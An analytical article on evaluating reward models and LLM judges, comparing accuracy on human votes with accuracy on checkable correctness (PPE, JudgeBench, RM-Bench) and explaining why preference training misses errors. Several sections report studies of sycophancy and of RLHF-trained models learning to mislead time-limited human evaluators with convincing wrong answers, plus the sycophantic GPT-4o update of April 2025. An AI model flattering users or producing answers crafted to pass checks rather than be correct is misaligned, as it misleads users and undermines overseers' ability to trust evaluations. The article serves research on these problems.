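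For a developer, a score of 44% is worse than 50%. Random guesses add noise to training that tends to average out, whereas a judge that is systematically wrong pushes the policy towards broken programs. In best-of-K sampling, such a judge also does more harm as the number of candidates grows. When the length rule picked among GPT-4o-mini's answers, its accuracy averaged over all five tests fell from 55% at the peak of the curve to 43% with all 32 answers.

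### How far is each score from its ceiling?

The two raw accuracies are hard to compare because a judge could score close to 100% on correctness, whereas the agreement ceiling limits its score on votes. A fairer comparison uses the share of the distance from chance to the ceiling that a judge has covered:

share covered = (accuracy − 50) / (ceiling − 50)

Comparing the two scores requires an estimate of the highest score a judge could achieve on human votes. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), which covers judges that output a distribution of scores instead of one number, cites a figure of about 63% for how often two annotators chose the same answer in an older Anthropic preference dataset. An ideal judge could score higher than this, because it would always side with the majority, while a second annotator is sometimes in the minority.

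If a share p of people prefers the same answer in every pair, two randomly chosen people agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this to 0.63 gives p ≈ 0.755, so a judge that always picked the majority's favourite would match about 75% of votes. That is the highest ceiling compatible with 63% agreement, and the ceiling is lower if some pairs divide people more than others. For example, if people agreed unanimously on 26% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, two people would still agree 63% of the time (26% plus half of 74%), but no judge could match more than 63% of the votes.

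Chatbot Arena's users and prompts are different, and each pair has only one vote, so agreement between voters can't be measured. Several prompted judges combined matched 68.6% of PPE's votes, so the ceiling on agreement with those votes is unlikely to be much lower. A ceiling of 75% is a reasonable working assumption, though it could be wrong by several points in either direction.

With that ceiling of 75%, Athene-RM-70B's 66.6% on votes is 16.6 points above the 50% expected by chance, or about two thirds of the possible 25. Its 69% on correctness is 19 points above chance, or 38% of the possible 50. That share varies widely between correctness tests, from 58% on MATH to 18% on GPQA.

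The comparison doesn't depend much on the exact ceiling for votes. If it were 80%, Athene-RM-70B would have covered 55% of the distance, and at 90% it would have covered 41%. The ceiling would have to be about 94% for the model to have covered the same share of the distance on both halves. Errors in the correctness labels don't change the comparison much either. If they lowered the correctness ceiling to 95%, the model would have covered 42% of the distance on that half instead of 38%.

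The common claim is right about how much room for improvement is left, but wrong about raw accuracy. "Good at preference" also overstates how well the models do, since the nine reward models cover an average of 45% of the distance on votes, compared with 39% for the length rule. On correctness, the nine models average 24%, and the length rule is below zero.

### Which half predicts a better-liked model?

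Frick and colleagues also tested which scores predict the results of training. They used each of the nine reward models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), and then had people compare the trained copies.

The training set had 8,000 prompts: 7,000 from Chatbot Arena, 500 from MMLU-Pro and 500 from MATH. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each, and a reward model scored them. The top-scoring answer became the "chosen" one, and the "rejected" one came from a randomly drawn rank, which was the same for every reward model. The nine runs therefore differed only in how the reward model had ordered the answers. For six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared the trained policies and three unmodified Llama models, seeing the models' names only after voting. They cast 12,190 votes, about 2,000 involving each model.

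The Arena scores below come from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the votes. Each has a margin of error of about 10 points.

| Reward model used in training | Votes (%) | Correctness (%) | Arena score of the policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 64 | 1200 |
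| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6 | 61 | 1189 |
| None (the starting model) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 61 | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models produced a policy that users liked no better than the starting model. Accuracy on votes was the best predictor of the outcome. The correctness scores also predicted it, though less well, and MATH was the most useful single test. The overall RewardBench score correlated negatively with the outcome. But Frick and colleagues had picked the nine partly for their high RewardBench scores, and a correlation among models that all score highly is unreliable.

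Nine models are also too few to establish that votes are the better predictor. The correlation with the Arena score, calculated from the table, is 0.71 for votes and 0.60 for correctness. Without Athene-RM-70B, they fall to 0.55 and 0.33. Votes have the higher correlation in both cases, but a few more reward models could reverse that.

The comparison is also biased towards votes. Chatbot Arena users supplied the votes in PPE and most of the training prompts, and they judged the resulting policies. A reward model that agrees with these users is likely to produce a policy they like. If the researchers had measured success by the share of correct answers to science questions, the correctness half of PPE might well have predicted it better.

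The result isn't completely circular, though, because other measures based on the same votes failed to predict the outcome. One was how well a reward model's average preferences reproduce the Arena's ranking of the 20 language models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had a rank correlation of 0.95 on this measure, but it had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs, and its policy finished near the bottom. This makes sense because DPO learns from comparisons between answers by the same model, and knowing which models are better overall doesn't help with those.

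Frick and colleagues also found that the correlation with the outcome rose to 0.80 when they scored each reward model mainly on the categories of prompt where it was least accurate, rather than on its average across categories. They suggest that a policy in training can exploit a weakness in any area.

The PPE votes may predict the final votes partly because both groups of voters like long, heavily formatted answers. Frick and colleagues recalculated the Arena scores with length and formatting as extra terms in the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates how each policy would do if style were equal. Athene-RM-70B's lead over the starting model shrank from 38 points to 32, and the order of the policies hardly changed. The PPE votes predicted the adjusted scores slightly less well than the original ones, while the correctness scores predicted both equally well. Style therefore explains some of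 the votes' advantage as a predictor, but apparently not most of it.

### JudgeBench

JudgeBench, by Tan and colleagues, measures only correctness and uses harder questions than most in PPE. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept the questions on which it gave both right and wrong answers. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question reliably will probably also have trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Of the 350 resulting pairs, 154 test academic knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 programming.

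Taking both answers in a pair from one model removes most differences in style, but it makes the test especially hard for that model. Tan and colleagues tested this with a second set of 270 pairs, built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs and 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's, so Claude's pairs seem to be harder for both models.

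Prompted and fine-tuned judges compare each pair in both orders and get no credit if their two verdicts contradict each other. Reward models score each answer separately, so order doesn't affect them.

| Judge | Type | Knowledge | Reasoning | Math | Coding | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, verdict only | Prompted | 44.2 | 48.0 | 66.1 | 61.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o, own answer first | Prompted | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
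| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, own answer first | Prompted | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, own answer first | Prompted | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| o3-mini (high), own answer first | Prompted | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |
| PandaLM | Fine-tuned | 9.1 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 16.7 | 13.1 |
| Prometheus2-8x7b | Fine-tuned | 41.6 | 39.8 | 50.0 | 23.8 | 40.3 |
| Skywork judge, 70B | Fine-tuned | 55.8 | 55.1 | 73.2 | 47.6 | 57.4 |
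| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | Reward model | 62.3 | 69.4 | 66.1 | 50.0 | 63.4 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | Reward model | 63.0 | 53.1 | 64.3 | 54.8 | 59.4 |

A prompted judge that flips a coin each time will be right in both answer orders only 25% of the time, and one that always picks the first answer will score zero. Only the reward models have a chance level of 50%. Tan and colleagues are therefore too harsh when they describe GPT-4o's 50.9% as no better than random guessing. PandaLM's 13% suggests that it is inconsistent, not that it prefers wrong answers.

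The different chance levels also matter for the paper's claim that small reward models perform on a par with much more powerful language models. Skywork's reward model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both score 64.3%, but Claude had to give the right verdict in both orders. Its accuracy in a single order would be 64% if it was wrong in both orders on every pair it failed, and 82% if it was wrong in only one. The true figure is presumably in between, so Claude is probably the better judge.

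Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has the highest JudgeBench score of the five reward models that Tan and colleagues tested, but the lowest correctness score of the nine in PPE. Chance may explain some of this difference, since a score around 60% on 350 pairs has a margin of error of about five points. PPE also uses answers from weaker models than JudgeBench does. A judge's accuracy on one set of checkable answers is therefore only a rough guide to its accuracy on another.

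DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini do far better than the others on reasoning and code. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply. More reasoning effort raised o3-mini's score from 70.6% (low) to 76.6% (medium) and 80.9% (high). The reasoning models' lead is much smaller on knowledge questions, where o3-mini's best score is only about 5 points above Claude's.

### Has the gap closed?

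The highest score that Tan and colleagues report is 80.9%, from o3-mini, a model from early 2025. Later models are much better at mathematics and code, so a current model would probably score well above that. JudgeBench is also easier for newer models because its wrong answers are GPT-4o's mistakes. To keep it difficult, someone would have to generate new pairs with a stronger model.

*Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) reports PPE scores for several newer judges, including two large general models. The five-test average in the table below includes IFEval, which Frick and colleagues also count as a test of correctness.

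| Judge | Votes | Five-test average | MATH | GPQA | MBPP-Plus | PPE overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RM-R1-7B (Distill) | 57.1 | 66.0 | 89.4 | 56.3 | 64.4 | 62.0 |
| FARE-8B | 63.4 | 61.8 | 79.3 | 55.2 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
| Mix-GRM (8B) | 65.9 | 63.8 | 86.7 | 54.8 | 55.2 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | – | – | – | – | – | 69.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | – | – | – | – | – | 76.4 |

Small judges still show a gap between votes and correctness. Mix-GRM, a generative reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained, covers about 64% of the distance to a 75% ceiling on votes and 28% of the distance on correctness. It nearly matches Athene-RM-70B on votes with far fewer parameters and beats it on MATH, but it is still close to guessing on GPQA and code. RM-R1-7B is stronger on correctness than on votes. It scores higher on MATH than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in 2024 but matches fewer votes than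 the length rule.

For the two large models, Zhang and colleagues give only an overall score, which combines votes and correctness. Weighting votes at about 44% and the five tests together at about 56% reproduces the smaller judges' overall scores to within 0.3 points. With the same weights, Athene-RM-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would both have scored about 68 in 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, at 69.0, is hardly better than that, but Gemini-3-Flash is more than 8 points higher.

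Most of Gemini's improvement must be in correctness, because there is so little room to improve on votes. Even if it matched 75% of votes, it would need about 78% on correctness to reach 76.4 overall. If it matched 67%, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it would need about 84%. It would then have covered 68% of the distance to the ceiling on both votes and correctness, leaving no gap between the two.

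This calculation depends on the assumed 75% ceiling and on a vote score that Zhang and colleagues don't report, so it can't establish that the gap has closed. But it makes it very likely that the strongest general models now have higher raw accuracy on checkable answers than on votes. Small reward models, which need much less compute to run during training, haven't made the same progress outside mathematics.

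## Why do models trained on preferences miss errors?

When a reward model learns from people's choices, the loss penalises it for overlooking an error only if the error changed what people chose. Many errors don't, because people miss them, especially in answers that are confident, well formatted or agreeable. The Bradley–Terry loss also mixes any remaining signal about correctness with every other reason for a choice. A judge may also miss an error because it can't solve the problem, but the other two causes would affect even a judge that could solve it.

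### Confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much different kinds of error lower people's ratings. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten types of error, and a separate group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source lowered it much less.

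A second experiment tested whether tone affects which errors people notice. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 new texts, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

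| Tone of the answer | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Misrepresentations, crowd | Misrepresentations, researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, which actually had the most. They missed errors even though their instructions asked them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. A reward model trained on such labels would wrongly learn to treat an assertive tone as a sign of accuracy.

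The researchers acknowledge that their own labels aren't an independent standard, and the subset they checked was small. Part of the difference in real errors arose because cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. But that doesn't explain why the crowd missed so many more of the errors in assertive answers.

Assertive answers also received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that tone caused the higher ratings, since better answers may sound more assertive. But the answers produced under the cautious instruction received the lowest ratings, even though they contained the fewest factual errors.

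### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is when a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, for instance by endorsing a user's mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 response pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data to find out whether human choices favour sycophancy. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then used a regression to predict the human choice from these features.

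The regression correctly predicted which answer was preferred in 71.3% of pairs it hadn't seen, about the same accuracy as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. However, no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

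Sharma and colleagues then collected 266 common misconceptions and tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. A user stated each misconception, and the model scored a sycophantic answer that agreed with the user and an answer that corrected the user. When the correction gave no explanation, the sycophantic answer scored higher 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

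These figures come from nearly a worst case. Another preference model picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, while people wrote the unexplained corrections, which were brief. The 95% therefore partly reflects a preference for a developed argument over an unexplained correction. The 45% is better evidence, because both answers in that comparison gave reasons.

Crowdworkers without internet access compared the same sycophantic answers with the explained corrections, and five people judged each pair. They generally preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them was the user who held the misconception, so they made mistakes because they couldn't always tell which argument was right, not because they were flattered.

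Training against a preference model doesn't always increase sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. During reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to give kinder feedback on arguments the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes.

The same preference model chose less sycophantic answers when the researchers began the conversation it was scoring with a request for truthful answers. Its weights had not changed, so it must have been able to detect some of the difference between truthful and sycophantic answers that its ordinary scores did not reflect.

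In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) qualify the idea that human choices teach models to flatter, noting that agreement is often appropriate because many users are right. They used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On a test set of 299 examples, its grades matched the majority of human labellers 92% of the time.

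The researchers applied this grader to three sets of human preference data. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

| Preference data | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
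| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Overall, people have a modest preference for answers that agree with the user. The two answers often agreed with the user equally, and where they differed, people chose the one that agreed more about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. In Anthropic's data, the preference is much stronger where the user is right than where agreeing would be a mistake (last column).

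Chatbot Arena shows the opposite pattern in the last column. Its voters often favoured answers that endorsed a bad moral claim, whereas the annotators for Community Alignment, from five countries, slightly disfavoured them. Arena users wrote the prompts themselves, so they may have liked being told they were right more than a third party would have liked reading the same answer. The datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure that this explains the difference.

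Even a preference for agreeing with correct users could cause errors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a reward model could learn from many such examples to score agreement highly in general. It would then also give high scores to responses that agree with users who are wrong.

Labelling the data with a language model instead of people doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. The same researchers searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an automated judge favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small Llama model with judging instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasised the values than when they suppressed them. Because the researchers had picked the values for this tendency, the result shows that the mechanism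 can work but doesn't measure how common it is. Emphasising randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

Sycophancy was still common in models tested in 2025. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which statements like "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average across seven model families. The rates ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%.

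### More convincing, but no more correct

If raters overlook errors, a policy may learn to make errors that are harder to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. In one, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

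For the reading task, they trained the policy once with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes and once with one built from people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This was reasonably close to how their evaluators checked programs, since in a pilot study the evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The simplified reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

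The researchers then hired 35 people for the reading task and 10 computer science and engineering students for the programming task. The evaluators had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program and earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after (%) | Wrong answers accepted, before → after (%) |
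| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, reward model from Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

People approved of the trained models' answers more often, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so changes in accuracy don't affect it. The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained models' answers. They used the full three minutes on the reading task for both versions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

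Training had made the model's wrong answers harder to catch. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one choice and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and people found its invented evidence more convincing. Its incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote.

A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, weakens the conclusion that ordinary RLHF causes this. They inspected the code and found that it cut the stories off so early that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, since a reward model that is given only an argument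 can reward only how plausible it sounds.

Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the Arena-based reward model, full stories, and Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at roughly 50% in the original setup. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. So the change of model or prompting also made some difference.

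They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. The programming setup had a milder version of the same fault, since it cut off roughly a third of the prompts. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read.

The human results still show that people with limited time accept many wrong answers when the arguments are good, but how often standard training produces such arguments is now in doubt. The reading experiment is best understood as one where the reward carried almost no information about correctness. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

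### One score for every reason

The Bradley–Terry loss can turn occasional oversights by raters into a preference for wrong answers. Suppose a plainly written right answer competes with a wrong answer that is better presented. Raters notice the error 30% of the time and then vote for the right answer. Otherwise they judge by presentation, and the better-presented answer wins 70% of those votes. The right answer's share of the votes is

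0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.51

The fitted score gap is ln(0.51 / 0.49), or about 0.04, so the reward model learns to score the two answers almost equally. If raters notice the error only 20% of the time, the right answer's share falls to

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44

and the gap becomes −0.24. The loss is now lowest when the wrong answer scores higher. The change happens when raters notice about 29% of errors. Collecting more votes of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would only estimate the 44% more precisely.

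The result can be worse when the answers are also compared with others. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain a theorem that applies when people disagree. With unlimited comparisons and complete freedom in assigning scores, the Bradley–Terry loss ranks each answer by the share of votes it would win against a randomly drawn alternative. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's score therefore depends on how it compares with all the alternatives, not just on one direct comparison.

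Suppose a question has four answers: right and polished, right and plain, wrong and polished, and wrong and plain. Raters compare every pair equally often and again notice the error 30% of the time. If they miss it and the answers are equally polished, their votes split evenly. If both answers contain the same error, only presentation matters. Each row shows the percentage of votes an answer wins against each of the others.

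| Answer | Against right, polished | Against wrong, polished | Against right, plain | Against wrong, plain | Average | Fitted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, polished | – | 65 | 70 | 79 | 71.3 | 0.70 |
| Wrong, polished | 35 | – | 49 | 70 | 51.3 | 0.04 |
| Right, plain | 30 | 51 | – | 65 | 48.7 | −0.04 |
| Wrong, plain | 21 | 30 | 35 | – | 28.7 | −0.70 |

The plain right answer narrowly beats the polished wrong one in a direct vote, but it gets a lower score because the polished wrong answer does better against the other two answers. A policy that starts from the plain wrong answer would gain 0.74 points by improving the presentation and only 0.66 by correcting the error.

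Halpern and colleagues mention that many developers reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's choice before training. This method ranks answers by how many pairs they win. In the example, it would rank the plain right answer above the polished wrong one, by two wins to one. But if raters noticed only 20% of errors, the majority would favour the polished wrong answer, and the data would no longer show that 44% of people had disagreed.

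### Right and wrong answers in different styles

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measures how much style interferes with judgments of correctness. Its more than 1,300 prompts cover chat, safety, mathematics and code, and each comes with one right and one wrong answer. For chat, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into its own answers, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers from GPT-4o and used known results or unit tests to find a right and a wrong one. The safety part, like that of the original RewardBench, mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that only sound dangerous.

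GPT-4o then rewrote every answer so that it existed in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. In the chat section, the short right answers average 40 tokens and the formatted ones 423. Comparing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt:

- In the three easy comparisons, the right answer has the more elaborate style.
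- In the three normal comparisons, both answers have the same style.
- In the three hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

One prompt concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored a correct one-sentence answer 4.48. It scored the same sentence 4.47 when "entanglement" replaced "superposition", which makes the answer wrong. Adding a vague clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the factual error barely lowers the answer's chance of being preferred, and the extra clause makes the wrong answer slightly more likely to be preferred than the correct one.

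The researchers tested nearly 40 reward models. The table shows eight of the top 20, with accuracy in percent. Guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 84.6 | 72.2 | 50.2 | 69.0 |
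| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 85.4 | 70.7 | 45.1 | 67.1 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 | 67.0 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

Skywork's model was the best overall, but its accuracy fell from 89.0% to 46.6% when style favoured the wrong answer instead of the right one. BTRM-Qwen2-7B's accuracy fell by 56 points. Both models judged correctness fairly well when the styles matched, so they could detect many of the errors, but style affected their scores more than the errors did.

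A judge can score well on the hard comparisons and still be influenced by style. SOLAR has the highest hard score in the table, but it does worse on the easy comparisons than on the hard ones, which suggests that it favours short, plain answers. The difference between the easy and hard scores is a better measure of style bias than the hard score alone. By that measure, SOLAR is less biased than the other judges, but in the opposite direction.

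The averages also hide large differences between subjects. Skywork's model averaged 95.7% on safety but only 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code. On the hard comparisons, it scored 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. The low code scores are consistent with Preference Proxy Evaluations, where code scores were below chance and longer programs were more often wrong.

Training data affects these results considerably. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models trained in the same way on different preference data. The model trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF averaged 60.1%, while the one trained on 2023 Chatbot Arena votes averaged 52.2%, barely above guessing. For all four datasets, the implicit reward model from Direct Preference Optimization scored 2 to 5 points higher than an ordinary reward model when the researchers could compare the trained policy's probabilities with those of the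 model it started from.

RM-Bench also tested whether its scores predict how well a policy does after training with a given reward model. Across four reward models, the scores had a correlation of 0.55 with policy results in mathematics, code and safety, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. With so few models, neither figure is precise, and the 0.55 correlation wasn't statistically significant.

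### Can separate scores or better data remove the bias?

An obvious fix is to give a reward model separate outputs for correctness and style. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, for example, gives each answer several scores, including one for correctness and one for verbosity. If the separation worked, right answers would get higher correctness scores than wrong ones regardless of length, and long answers would differ from short ones mainly in their verbosity scores.

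When Liu and colleagues plotted the two scores, the correctness scores of right and wrong answers differed clearly only in the safety section and overlapped heavily in mathematics and code. Naming an output "correctness" is evidently not enough to make it measure correctness. The reward model also needs labels that reflect errors and the ability to detect those errors.

Another approach is to estimate the effect of style with an extra term in the Bradley–Terry formula, as Frick and colleagues did for the Arena scores, and leave that term out when scoring answers. In the four-answer example, the style term would account for 0.74 points, and right answers would then score 0.66 higher than wrong ones, regardless of polish.

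This works in the example because every combination of correctness and presentation appears equally often. If the polished answers in the training data were always wrong, the formula couldn't separate the two effects. A confident or subtly flattering tone is also harder to measure than length or formatting. Most importantly, subtracting the effect of style can't add information that the votes lack. If raters never noticed the error, the right answer would still have no advantage after the correction.

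Training on deliberately chosen pairs can address biases that are harder to measure. The OffsetBias data contains pairs in which the worse answer has features that judges tend to overrate. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where style favours the wrong answer, the reward model trained with this data scored 50.2%, which is about chance. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, another reward model built on Llama 3, scored 43.3%. The OffsetBias model's normal score was about 1 point higher than FsfairX's, and its easy score was 2 points lower. These results are consistent with the extra data making the model rely less on style without making it much better at finding errors.

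Cleaner data seems to have helped much more. For Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025), Skywork collected about 40 million response pairs and trained on a filtered set of 26 million. People checked labels in the early stages, and language models then extended the process to the rest. By Skywork's own figures, the 8-billion-parameter version averages above 90% on RM-Bench, compared with 70.1% for the best model of 2024. The average gives equal weight to easy, normal and hard comparisons, so the model's accuracy on hard ones must be above 70% even if it scored perfectly on the other two.

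Skywork's new model improved on the near-chance hard scores of 2024 while still using a single number and the Bradley–Terry loss, so neither made those scores unavoidable. The gain may be smaller on new material, because RM-Bench had been public for months and its pairs follow a recognisable pattern. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from better labels and how much from more labels.

Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained annotators with incentives to be accurate, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest rebalancing the data so that it doesn't reward agreement when correction is needed. Incentives alone are probably not enough. Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators up to twice as much for a correct verdict on the reading task, and the evaluators still accepted most of the trained models' wrong answers.

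### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This is a diagnosis made after the fact, not a controlled experiment, and because the update combined several changes, the account can't establish how much the ratings contributed.

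Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks and went ahead. The user trial couldn't have made up for the missing test, because it measured much the same thing as the thumbs ratings, which was whether people liked the answers.

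The episode is stronger evidence about feedback from users than about feedback from hired annotators, a distinction Chandna and colleagues also draw. An annotator reading someone else's conversation may not notice that an answer is wrong. A user who gives a thumbs-up to praise for a bad plan has another reason to miss the problem, because the plan is their own.

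## Must a judge be able to solve the problem it is judging?

Better labels can't help a judge that has no way of telling a right answer from a wrong one. A language model that can't do a particular integral may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is correct, whatever data it learned from. How often this happens depends on how closely judging is tied to solving. Two common intuitions about this connection contradict each other.

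There are two opposing views on whether a judge must be able to solve the problem it is judging. One is that it need not, because checking is easier than solving. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to check that answer. The other view is that nobody can grade what they can't do; for example, a teacher who knows no Latin can't mark a Latin translation.

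Both can be true, as a "Zebra puzzle" shows. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of questions with objectively correct answers, uses puzzles of this kind. Three people stand in a line, each with a different food, nationality and hobby. The person who likes garlic is on the far left. The Thai person is somewhere to the right of the person who likes magic tricks. The Chinese person is between the one who likes cucumber and the one who likes puzzles. What is the Thai person's hobby?

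Checking an answer is easier than solving the problem if the answer contains what the judge needs to confirm it, but can be just as hard if it doesn't. For example, the answer to one logic puzzle about people's foods, nationalities and hobbies is "filmmaking". A judge who sees only that word has to solve the puzzle to know whether it is right. If the answer gives the whole line-up, with everyone's food, nationality and hobby, the judge can check it against the clues in a few seconds.

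### Judges on questions they got wrong

White and colleagues ran a small test of whether language models that struggle with a hard question also struggle to judge answers to it. They used Zebra puzzles and problems from American school maths competitions. The results suggested that the models struggle with both, though the researchers called the evidence "not definitive".

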